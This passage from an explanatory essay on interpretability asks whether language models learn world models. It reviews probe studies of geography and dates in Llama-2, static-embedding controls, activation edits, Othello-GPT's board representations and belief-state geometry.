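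The other interpretation is that the model learns information about the world, which reaches it through word statistics. "Ski" and "December" occur together because it snows in winter. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the time of year produces the word counts, and the embeddings recover the time of year even after the researchers delete the most direct evidence of it.

One can test this view by checking whether the geometry matches facts outside the text. Storan and colleagues generalised the theory from shifts along a line or cycle to any symmetry. In Bach's chorales, the relevant symmetries are moving a chord up or down and inverting it. There, the theory predicted the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Other researchers had found that language models place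 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues matched this sphere to the objects' true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled labels. They also found the finer waves that the theory predicts on a sphere.

Word counts from four stargazing guides gave a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled labels. The researchers chose these four from 24 astronomy books because their counts correlated with true positions. This selection favours the result, though only about one of the 24 books should show such a correlation by chance. In a general Wikipedia sample 130 times as large, the correlation was 0.01, because the names mostly had other meanings there.

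I think this evidence supports the second interpretation, with the qualification that the embeddings recover the world as people write about it. For instance, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

Neither interpretation shows whether a model uses what it has recovered. A static embedding performs no computation, yet it contains the circle of months, and GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but fails at weekday arithmetic. The theory therefore explains why the feature reading so often succeeds but doesn't establish the mechanism reading. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) similarly distinguishes accounts of a static geometry from its own subject, which is how the layers of a real model transform that geometry.

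The word "May" illustrates such a transformation. Because it is also a verb, its static embedding lies off the circle of months. When Gemma 2 2B is given "May" alone, the word's representation stays off the circle in every layer. When the model is given "The month of the year is May", the representation moves towards the circle from layer to layer. Co-occurrence explains the circle, but the move depends on how the model processes the sentence.

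An invented town, as in the earlier example, is a cleaner test of the world-model reading than cases in which word counts misrepresent the world, because it has no row in any table of training counts. London and New York, for example, may occur together unusually often for cities an ocean apart, but static embeddings could correct for this because each city also occurs with thousands of other words. Seasonal words restored the order of the months in the same way.

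## Place and time

Word counts alone can produce a map, so finding one inside a language model may be weaker evidence of what the model has learned than it seems. In the best-known example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) extracted a literal map of the world from the activations of Llama-2 models and took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics.

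### Extracting the map

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activation at its last token in every layer, and fitted ridge regression probes to predict a date or a latitude and longitude. They tested the probes on names left out of the fitting, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. Anything worse than that scores below 0. The table gives the scores for a layer 60% of the way through each model.

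| List | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

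The linear probes' accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The probes were more accurate on larger models, and much more accurate on the Llama-2 models than on the Pythia models, which were trained on far less text. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions worse.

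### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious doubt about this map themselves. Suppose that the model does not represent latitude at all and only has a separate direction φ for each country, all nearly perpendicular to each other. Ridge regression could then learn the weights

w = L₁φ₁ + L₂φ₂ + L₃φ₃ + …,

where L₁ is the average latitude of the first country, and so on. This probe would place every town at the average latitude of its country. The geography would come from the researchers' labels, and the model would contribute only the knowledge of which country each town is in.

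Such a probe could still have a high R². For example, the latitudes of Oslo, Tromsø, Mombasa and Lodwar are about 60, 70, −4 and 3 degrees. Predicting 65 for both Norwegian cities and −0.5 for both Kenyan ones gives squared errors that add up to 74.5, while the squared differences from the four cities' average latitude add up to about 4,365. The R² is therefore about 0.98, although the predictions don't show which Norwegian city is farther north.

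To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes, leaving out one country, state, century or other block at a time. For each omitted place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A perfect probe would score 0 and random guessing 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed it (0.115 against 0.119).

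When a country was left out of the training data, the probes tended to put it in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders could produce the same result. They concluded that the models had some basic ingredients of a world model, but only conjectured that a fuller causal model uses them.

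### The static-embedding control

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static embeddings of the world places and historical figures. The probe's input was the average of the fixed vectors for the words in each name, with no processing by a language model. Across three sets of embeddings, R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. On the same lists, Llama-2 7B reached 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

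Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one fixed vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table covers only the places and people that have such a vector. Where a cell has two numbers, they are for latitude and longitude.

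| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

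The entity vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2. For places, they match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so predicting the wrong continent for a few places can offset better accuracy elsewhere. Pythia presumably makes more of these large errors.

A predictor that uses only each place's true country, and guesses that country's average position, beats every row of the table. This predictor, which Barenholtz calls an oracle, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. It would score 0 in the third column, which gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average from both. Llama-2 has the highest correlations in that column, but they are still modest. On the slightly larger set of places that GloVe covers, replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average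 prediction for the country raised its R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this discards all the probe's information about positions within countries. For historical figures, the century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the list spans almost 3,000 years. Within a century, no representation orders people with a correlation above 0.14.

Barenholtz also looked at which words' vectors are closest to those of place names in each part of the world. The names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", places farther west to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places to "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can combine thousands of such associations to predict coordinates, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

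Barenholtz concludes only that accuracy on held-out names can't distinguish a map from rich word associations, which leaves open whether Llama-2 has a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes a similar argument from the philosophy of mind. A model's activations may resemble the world only because they resemble the statistics of text, which resemble the world. Williams counts the resemblance to the world as representation only if the model exploits it, so that its success at some task depends on how closely its activations match the world.

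Location can be partly predicted even from an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections in a trained model, and 0.53 and 0.47 in a model of the same design with random weights. The comparison makes the trained model's score more convincing, but the paper notes that it does not show that the model uses these coordinates.

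### Leaving out whole continents and periods

A random split of the names tests a probe on new towns in countries that also appear in its training data. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out each of five continents in turn, fitting the probe on the other four, and pooling the predictions for the omitted continents. For dates of death, Barenholtz used the same procedure with five periods, each containing about the same number of people.

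| Representation | R², held-out continents (latitude / longitude) | R², held-out periods |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

When continents were left out of the probes' training data, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. But the mean in the formula for R² includes the omitted continent, which the probe was not trained on. Suppose there were only two continents, of equal size, with every place at 90 degrees west on one and 90 degrees east on the other. Guessing the overall mean, 0, would always be wrong by 90 degrees. A probe trained on one continent that predicted that continent's average for every place on the other would be wrong by 180 degrees, so its R² would be 1 − 180²/90² = −3. Guessing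 the average of the remaining continents always scores below zero in this test if the continents' averages differ, so a negative score does not mean that the activations contain no geography.

The errors are still very large. Llama-2's median error under a random split was 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude. When the probe was trained without any American places, its median error for the Americas was 27 degrees of latitude and 152 of longitude. Among regions left out of training in this way, Asia had the smallest latitude error, with a median of 6.5 degrees.

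Probes have trouble with longitude partly because they treat it as a straight line. Pythia's median longitude error for Oceania was 181 degrees, although no two places on Earth are more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, instead trained probes to minimise distance on a globe. Their map separated Chinese from Japanese cities, which the ordinary method had mixed together. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found tentative evidence that embeddings represent longitude as a loop.

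The failure on continents rules out a simple map with one straight latitude axis and one straight longitude axis for the whole world, both of which can be found from any part of it. The model could still have the kind of curved map that Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts. It could represent the Americas in an orderly way that a probe fitted elsewhere cannot read.

Time gave better results, but mostly where the probe could interpolate. When the omitted period lay between others, Llama-2's median error was 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years under a random split. The error rose to 509 years for the earliest period, which ended in 1150, and 337 years for the latest, which began in 1815. The entity vectors matched Llama-2 on a random split but scored −0.27 on held-out periods, compared with 0.19 for Llama-2. Only 63% of the figures had an entity vector, so the two sets of people differed,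 but the gap suggests that Llama-2 arranges dates more consistently across periods.

### What the transformer adds

The entity vectors also had advantages over Llama-2. Wikipedia2Vec starts from the right article, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name alone. The Wikipedia2Vec vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore uses them to prove that fixed associations can achieve such scores, not as a fair comparison with Llama-2. Llama-2 had the advantage of larger vectors, with 4,096 numbers against 300 for the static vectors, but reducing its activations to 300 principal components lowered R² by only about 0.02.

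Llama-2's activations also seem to contain more information about positions within countries than the main comparison suggests. A probe fitted on the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39.

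The list of American places is a natural test of whether places are ordered correctly within a country, but Barenholtz did not analyse it. Gurnee and Tegmark obtained an R² of 0.80 on it with Llama-2 7B, and leaving out a state hurt performance less than leaving out a country did on the world list. However, knowing only which state each place is in could produce much of that score, just as knowing only the country could on the world list. About a quarter of the names on the world list even included the state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

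I think these results fit a patchwork of regional information better than a list of countries or an accurate map. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that the model locates places relative to reference points at several scales, from continents to neighbourhoods. This will be hard to test with probes alone, because a probe trained on enough labels can construct a map from many kinds of regional information.

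### Changing a place or a date

Static vectors don't produce answers, so they can't explain how changing a model's activations affects its answers. Gurnee and Tegmark ran experiments of this kind on single neurons. They found neurons whose input or output weights resembled the probes' directions and whose responses tracked location or date for every type of name. In one test, they fixed a "time neuron" in Llama-2 7B at different values while the model completed sentences saying a song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing this one neuron changed the decade the model predicted.

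Switching such neurons off gave less clear results. Without one space neuron, the model became worse at predicting climate classifications, and without another it often failed to predict "Europe" in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". But without the time neurons, the predictions that worsened most were mainly titles, such as an album's name after the release date of its fourth single. The date may help the model recall the album, or the neurons may be related to pop music as much as to time. *The Other Mind* (2025) later found that time neurons encode years on a roughly logarithmic scale around a reference year, to some extent in all ten models it tested.

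Chen and colleagues tested the map in GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They used a probe to adjust each city's activation in the middle of the network, then asked the model which country the city was in. Moving the activation so that the probe placed the city closer to its true location improved accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while moving it farther away reduced accuracy to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already performing near its best, so better coordinates could not help much. But moving an activation away from the true location for 80 steps could also damage it in other ways.

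They also changed Tokyo's activation so that the probe placed it in Buenos Aires. A separate classifier they had trained on the model's last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, but not by enough to change its answer. A question about countries is also a poor test of whether the model has a map, because a model with only a list of countries could respond in the same way. Questions about distance or daylight would be a better test.

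Dates and other quantities allow finer tests, because a small change should produce a small difference in the answer. The experiment on Karl Popper's year of birth is part of a larger study, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). In Llama-2 13B, the rank correlation between the size of the change and the year in the answer averaged 0.84 across 100 people. For longitude, the correlation was only 0.55.

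The changes were not very specific. Moving activations along the direction for birth year also changed the answers about death year, with a correlation of 0.68. That is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But across many properties, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama-2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of these directions represent a general scale from small to large, which the model converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. Moving activations along one of them raised the stated population of the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

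### Spatial relations and the present year

Spatial relations between objects are a harder case for static vectors. "The cup is above the book" and "The book is above the cup" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studied such sentences in a Llama model. Probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising when the sentence contains the word "above". More interestingly, the two objects' activations formed mirrored patterns, as expected when one object is above the other.

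The study also tested whether the vectors for spatial relations can be added. In a space reduced to a few principal components, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" pointed in almost the same direction as the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". The average angle between the sum and the diagonal vector was 6 degrees across four such diagonals. In the full activation space it was 67 degrees, so addition leaves out much of what the model represents about these sentences.

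The researchers then added the vector for a relation just before the model named an object's direction. The model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". The vectors therefore affect the answer, but the answer was the relation's name, so they may only have made that word more likely. A stronger test would move the cup below the book and check whether the model's answer for the book also changes to "above the cup".

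Experiments on reasoning tasks provide causal evidence that models use their representations of time. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave small models short texts about when three people did something, then asked questions such as who did it first. The models represented dates, times and durations on circles, lines and other shapes, and the shape changed with the question. Adding noise to the subspace that contained the relevant shape made the answers worse, while the same amount of noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

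*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether a model's answers about time are consistent. A model that completes "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will" treats some year between them as the present. Across 13 models, the preferred tense changed on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. In OLMo2 7B, DAS found a single direction that controlled the choice of tense, and replacing one year's component along that direction with another year's changed the tense to match. In early layers, though, the replacement also worked more than 90% of the time when it came from a four-digit number that was not a date.

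The models tested have a causal mechanism for choosing a verb's tense from a year, but no single representation of the present that determines both the tense they use and the year they say it is. A system prompt with a new year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but moved the point at which the tense changed in only 1.7%. Editing the model's weights could move either one, but an edit that worked for the tense left the stated year almost unchanged.

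## Models trained on games and other small worlds

In a board game, a short program can compute the full state after every move, so researchers can compare a model's activations with the whole state. Experiments on places and dates compare activations with only a few facts at a time, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a sentence about Tokyo. Researchers can also train a model only on lists of moves, so that it cannot have learned the state from a written description.

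### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "D3, C5, ..." records where the players put discs but not each disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, with each move as one token. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves and every game that began with it. The error rate rose only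 to 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer of the model, not much better than about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, and the team concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

A nonlinear probe may do part of the computation itself, so they also tested whether editing the model's activations changed its predicted moves. They chose one disc and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. This colour change alters which moves are legal. If the new board allowed N moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Measured against the new board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors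 before the edit and 0.12 after it.

A second set of tests used edited boards that no legal game can reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result in the paper because no training game could have contained such a board. The later layers must therefore compute legal moves from the squares, at least in large part.

The best results came from repeating the edit in five successive layers. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after an edit to a single layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the layers to scratch paper, since several layers write the board state and several read it. An edit to one layer can therefore fail even when the model uses its representation of the board.

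### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that the nonlinear probe reached with the black and white labels.

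Simple arithmetic explains the jump. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × p = +1, which happens for (m, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear probe computes am + cp + b, with weights a and c and constant b. Its scores for the two black cases add up to 2b, as do its scores for the two white cases. It therefore can't put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it, even though it can read m and p perfectly.

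So the same information can be linear under one description and nonlinear under another. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents the squared distance used in Newton's law of gravity. For Othello, the relative description is natural because the rules are the same for both players and the model predicts both players' moves.

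The new directions also simplified the edits. Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 achieved by gradient descent through the nonlinear probe. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reported near-perfect edits with linear probes.

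An accuracy of 99% sounds less remarkable once one considers how much of the board is easy. A square that nobody has played on is empty, and many discs still have the colour they started with. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by giving a linear classifier only the record of who played on each square and when, with no flips worked out. The last column shows how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the probe on the activations closes:

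| Labels | Record of placements | Model's activations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.2% | 74.5% | −7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 80.3% | 98.6% | 93% |

The linear probe for black and white was less accurate than the record of placements, so its accuracy gave no evidence that the model had computed any flips. The probe for mine and yours recovered nearly all the information that flips add to that record.

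### When the model does not use the board

Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the model does not always work out the board before the legal moves. If it did, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves, but this often fails in the second half of a game. From about move 30, the correct set of legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The pattern persisted when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

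The model's board representation still affects its predictions late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut based on which squares are empty could do well. Editing that representation after move 30 cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the same task, or that it first makes a rough prediction and then refines it using the board representation.

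The difference between what a probe can read and what the model uses is clearer in smaller models. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. A model with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations about as accurately as from the first layer of the full model (91%). But when they changed the activation to match a different board, the one-layer model's predictions did not change to fit the new board, while those of a model with four layers and one head did.

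In the eight-layer model, editing one layer at a time worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits had almost no effect in the last two layers, where the probes were at or near their most accurate. Hazineh and colleagues think that the model uses its representation of the board in the middle layers but not in later ones.

The architecture may explain much of this. A move is legal only if several squares have the right contents together, for example an empty square next to an opponent's disc with one of the player's own discs beyond it. Apart from normalisation, a transformer's final step scores each move with a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which can't check for such a combination. In the one-layer model, the board becomes readable only after the single layer, when just the final step remains. The model's linear board code, like GPT-2's circle of weekdays, supports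 the feature reading but not the mechanism reading.

### A bag of local rules

Work in 2024 suggested that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of rules that each cover a small part of the board. For instance, one neuron in layer 1 roughly implements the rule that if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. A transformer can't update the board after every move in one pass, as a person following the game would, because it would need about as many layers as the game has moves.

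The rule is often right, because a move at A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move could have been legal because it trapped discs along a diagonal, in which case the discs in the row may not have changed colour. Other neurons then have to correct the error.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree to predict its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing the neurons' activity with the trees' predictions left the model's play largely intact, while removing the neurons damaged it badly.

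Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules by switching off, for each square, the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a certain diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The effect is fairly specific to the pattern, but in most positions the model still gave the move substantial probability. They infer that other mechanisms contribute, and cite work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following rules of this kind.

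The edits show that a bag of heuristics can be compatible with a world model. Later layers use the board representation to choose moves, even when the board is impossible, regardless of how the early layers assemble it. But the heuristics cast doubt on whether the model represents the *rules* in any general form. A program could use a single rule that a line of trapped discs changes colour and apply it everywhere on the board, whereas Othello-GPT seems to have many separate rules for particular squares. Othello-GPT may represent the board explicitly but follow the game's rules without representing them, as Smith's chess program did.

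*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looked for the rules more directly. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell apart moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the other player could make. The paper also detected illegal moves without labels, from changes in the distance between activations at successive moves. This method ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% when it used distances among the features of one type of SAE. The paper did not test the effect of editing the activations, so the probes might be detecting that the model considered a move unlikely rather than anything it uses to rule moves out.

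The training data make a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 140,000 games from human championships. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5% of the time, and even the nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9% of squares. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues in which such a model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The model trained on random games treated identical boards alike. Random games cover a wider range of boards than expert games, but there were also more than a hundred times as many of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether variety or number made the difference.

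### Seven language models on the same game

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1%. When trained on 200,000 games, the models that started from random weights had error rates between 14% and 21%. Pretraining on language usually made the results worse. For example, after 20,000 random games, GPT-2's error rate was 27% without pretraining and 32% with it.

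When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were about 3–6%. If a model updated the board after its own first move, one would expect its error rate on the second move to be about the same as on the first.

Yuan and Søgaard argue mainly from similarity between models. They fitted linear maps between different models' last-layer activations on the same games, and the mapped activations had average cosine similarities of roughly 0.7 to 0.97. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes for a shared model of the board. But the models they compared had each seen only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 27–38% of the time on random games. The similarity between models that make so many illegal moves may come from something simpler than the board, such as the number of moves so far or which squares are already taken.

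They also found that a square's vector was often most similar to that of a neighbouring square. This could reflect knowledge of the board's layout, but it could also come from statistics about which squares players use close together in a game, just as word counts produce a circle of months.

*MetaOthello* (2026) argues that similar representations need not have similar uses. It trains each model on several variants of Othello, then uses the directions a probe finds for one variant to edit the model's representation of the board in another.

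### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves so far in an Othello game determine the board exactly, but in many other settings the data leave the state uncertain, and the best possible predictor has to track the probability of each possible state. Researchers call these probabilities a belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about what a model thinks.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated data with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and print a token at each step. One of their examples prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. We can call its three states Zero, One and Random, after what it prints next.

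Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The machine must have been in One, which always prints a 1, or in Random, which prints it half the time. The odds are two to one, so the machine is now in Random with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. If the next token is 0, the same reasoning gives Zero and One a probability of 1/2 each. In general, the update after token x is

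η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where η is the list of probabilities and the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the machine in state i prints x and moves to state j.

After "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "01", when the machine is certainly in the Random state. But the token after next is always 0 following "01", while following "10" it is 1 three quarters of the time. A predictor that kept only the odds for the next token would lose information it needs one step later. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors models that represent more than those odds.

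If there are three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one machine, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on that machine's output and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number activations to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal. It developed gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the map sent all the activations to the middle of the triangle.

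A second machine printed two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. A linear map could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variance in distances between the model's representations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

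This gives the Othello results a theoretical basis. In random play, the board and the player to move determine the probabilities of all future moves, so the belief state is in effect the board. The theory doesn't require a linear code, however. A hand-built transformer solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear code reflects what training tends to find.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks and describes attention as moving information within the space of beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives the geometry from the requirement that contexts with nearby belief states lead to similar predictions about the future. Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs, and they acknowledge that they did not show that the model performs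 the updates. Their machines had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or ordinary text, the full list of probabilities would have more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model would have to compress it.

### Decoding the state of a story

Short stories with simple rules lie between games and ordinary text. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the kitchen, the football is in the kitchen, although no sentence states this. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) tried to recover such facts after every sentence of the bAbI stories, which are artificial texts about people carrying objects between rooms.

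Liu recorded the activation of Qwen2.5 7B at the end of each sentence. A linear probe for each object's location was right only 42% of the time, while a more elaborate decoder was right 98.1% of the time. The decoder estimated where each person was and who held each object, and used each sentence to decide whether those facts had changed. It then applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and any other object stays put.

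The decoder can track the story itself, so the second figure is not good evidence that the language model does. When Liu replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the words in the current sentence, which contain nothing about earlier sentences, the decoder scored 98.5%. From "Mary went to the kitchen", it needs to learn only that Mary has moved there. It can store earlier events itself, and Liu supplied the rule about carried objects. Five language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all gave results between 97.2% and 98.7%, as one would expect if the decoder does the tracking.

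The simple probe's low score doesn't show that the model fails to track the story either, because Liu recorded only one activation per sentence. The model might store Mary's location at her name, or retrieve it only when a question requires it. Liu concludes that interventions are needed to find out.

### From small worlds to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn nothing beyond correlations among tokens. It computes the state of the board, which is not given in its training data, represents that state along readable directions and uses it to choose moves. This shows that such learning is possible, but doesn't make it likely that a given language model has a comparable representation of geography, because the experiment's conditions were unusually favourable. The model was trained on 20 million games of Othello,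 every token was a move, and because the players moved at random, only the board and whose turn it was were useful for prediction.

Ordinary text offers many other clues. The theory of belief states implies that training rewards a model for distinguishing two situations only if the difference affects later text. What people write about a town depends heavily on its country and very little on its exact latitude. Llama-2's map, which seemed best described as a patchwork of regional information, may therefore be roughly what good prediction requires.

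Probes on language models are also harder to evaluate than probes on Othello models. In Othello, a program gives the true board, so a perfect probe would score 100%, and Garg could calculate how much of the board follows from the placements alone. For the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, Garg could compute only a baseline from the spelling of the names. It reached an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide, well below the probes on the Llama-2 models. For New York City it reached 0.33, better than the probe on the 7B model and close to the one on the 70B model. It is also harder to choose what to probe for, as researchers did in Othello between black and white and mine and yours, because nobody knows which variables a language model's representations use.

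Researchers have only begun to look for belief states in models trained on natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for groups of SAE features that span a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a group may not encode probabilities of hidden states, because features can also form one by dividing up a continuous variable, as the character-count features did. The paper presents its two strongest examples as preliminary.

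The form of the Othello test does carry over. A researcher changes one fact about the state and works out in advance everything else that should change. In Liu's stories, a researcher could change the model's representation of Mary's location from the kitchen to the garden while she is holding the football. If the model tracks the story, it should then place the football in the garden too. If she had already put the football down, its location should stay the same.

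## Truth, emotion and pain

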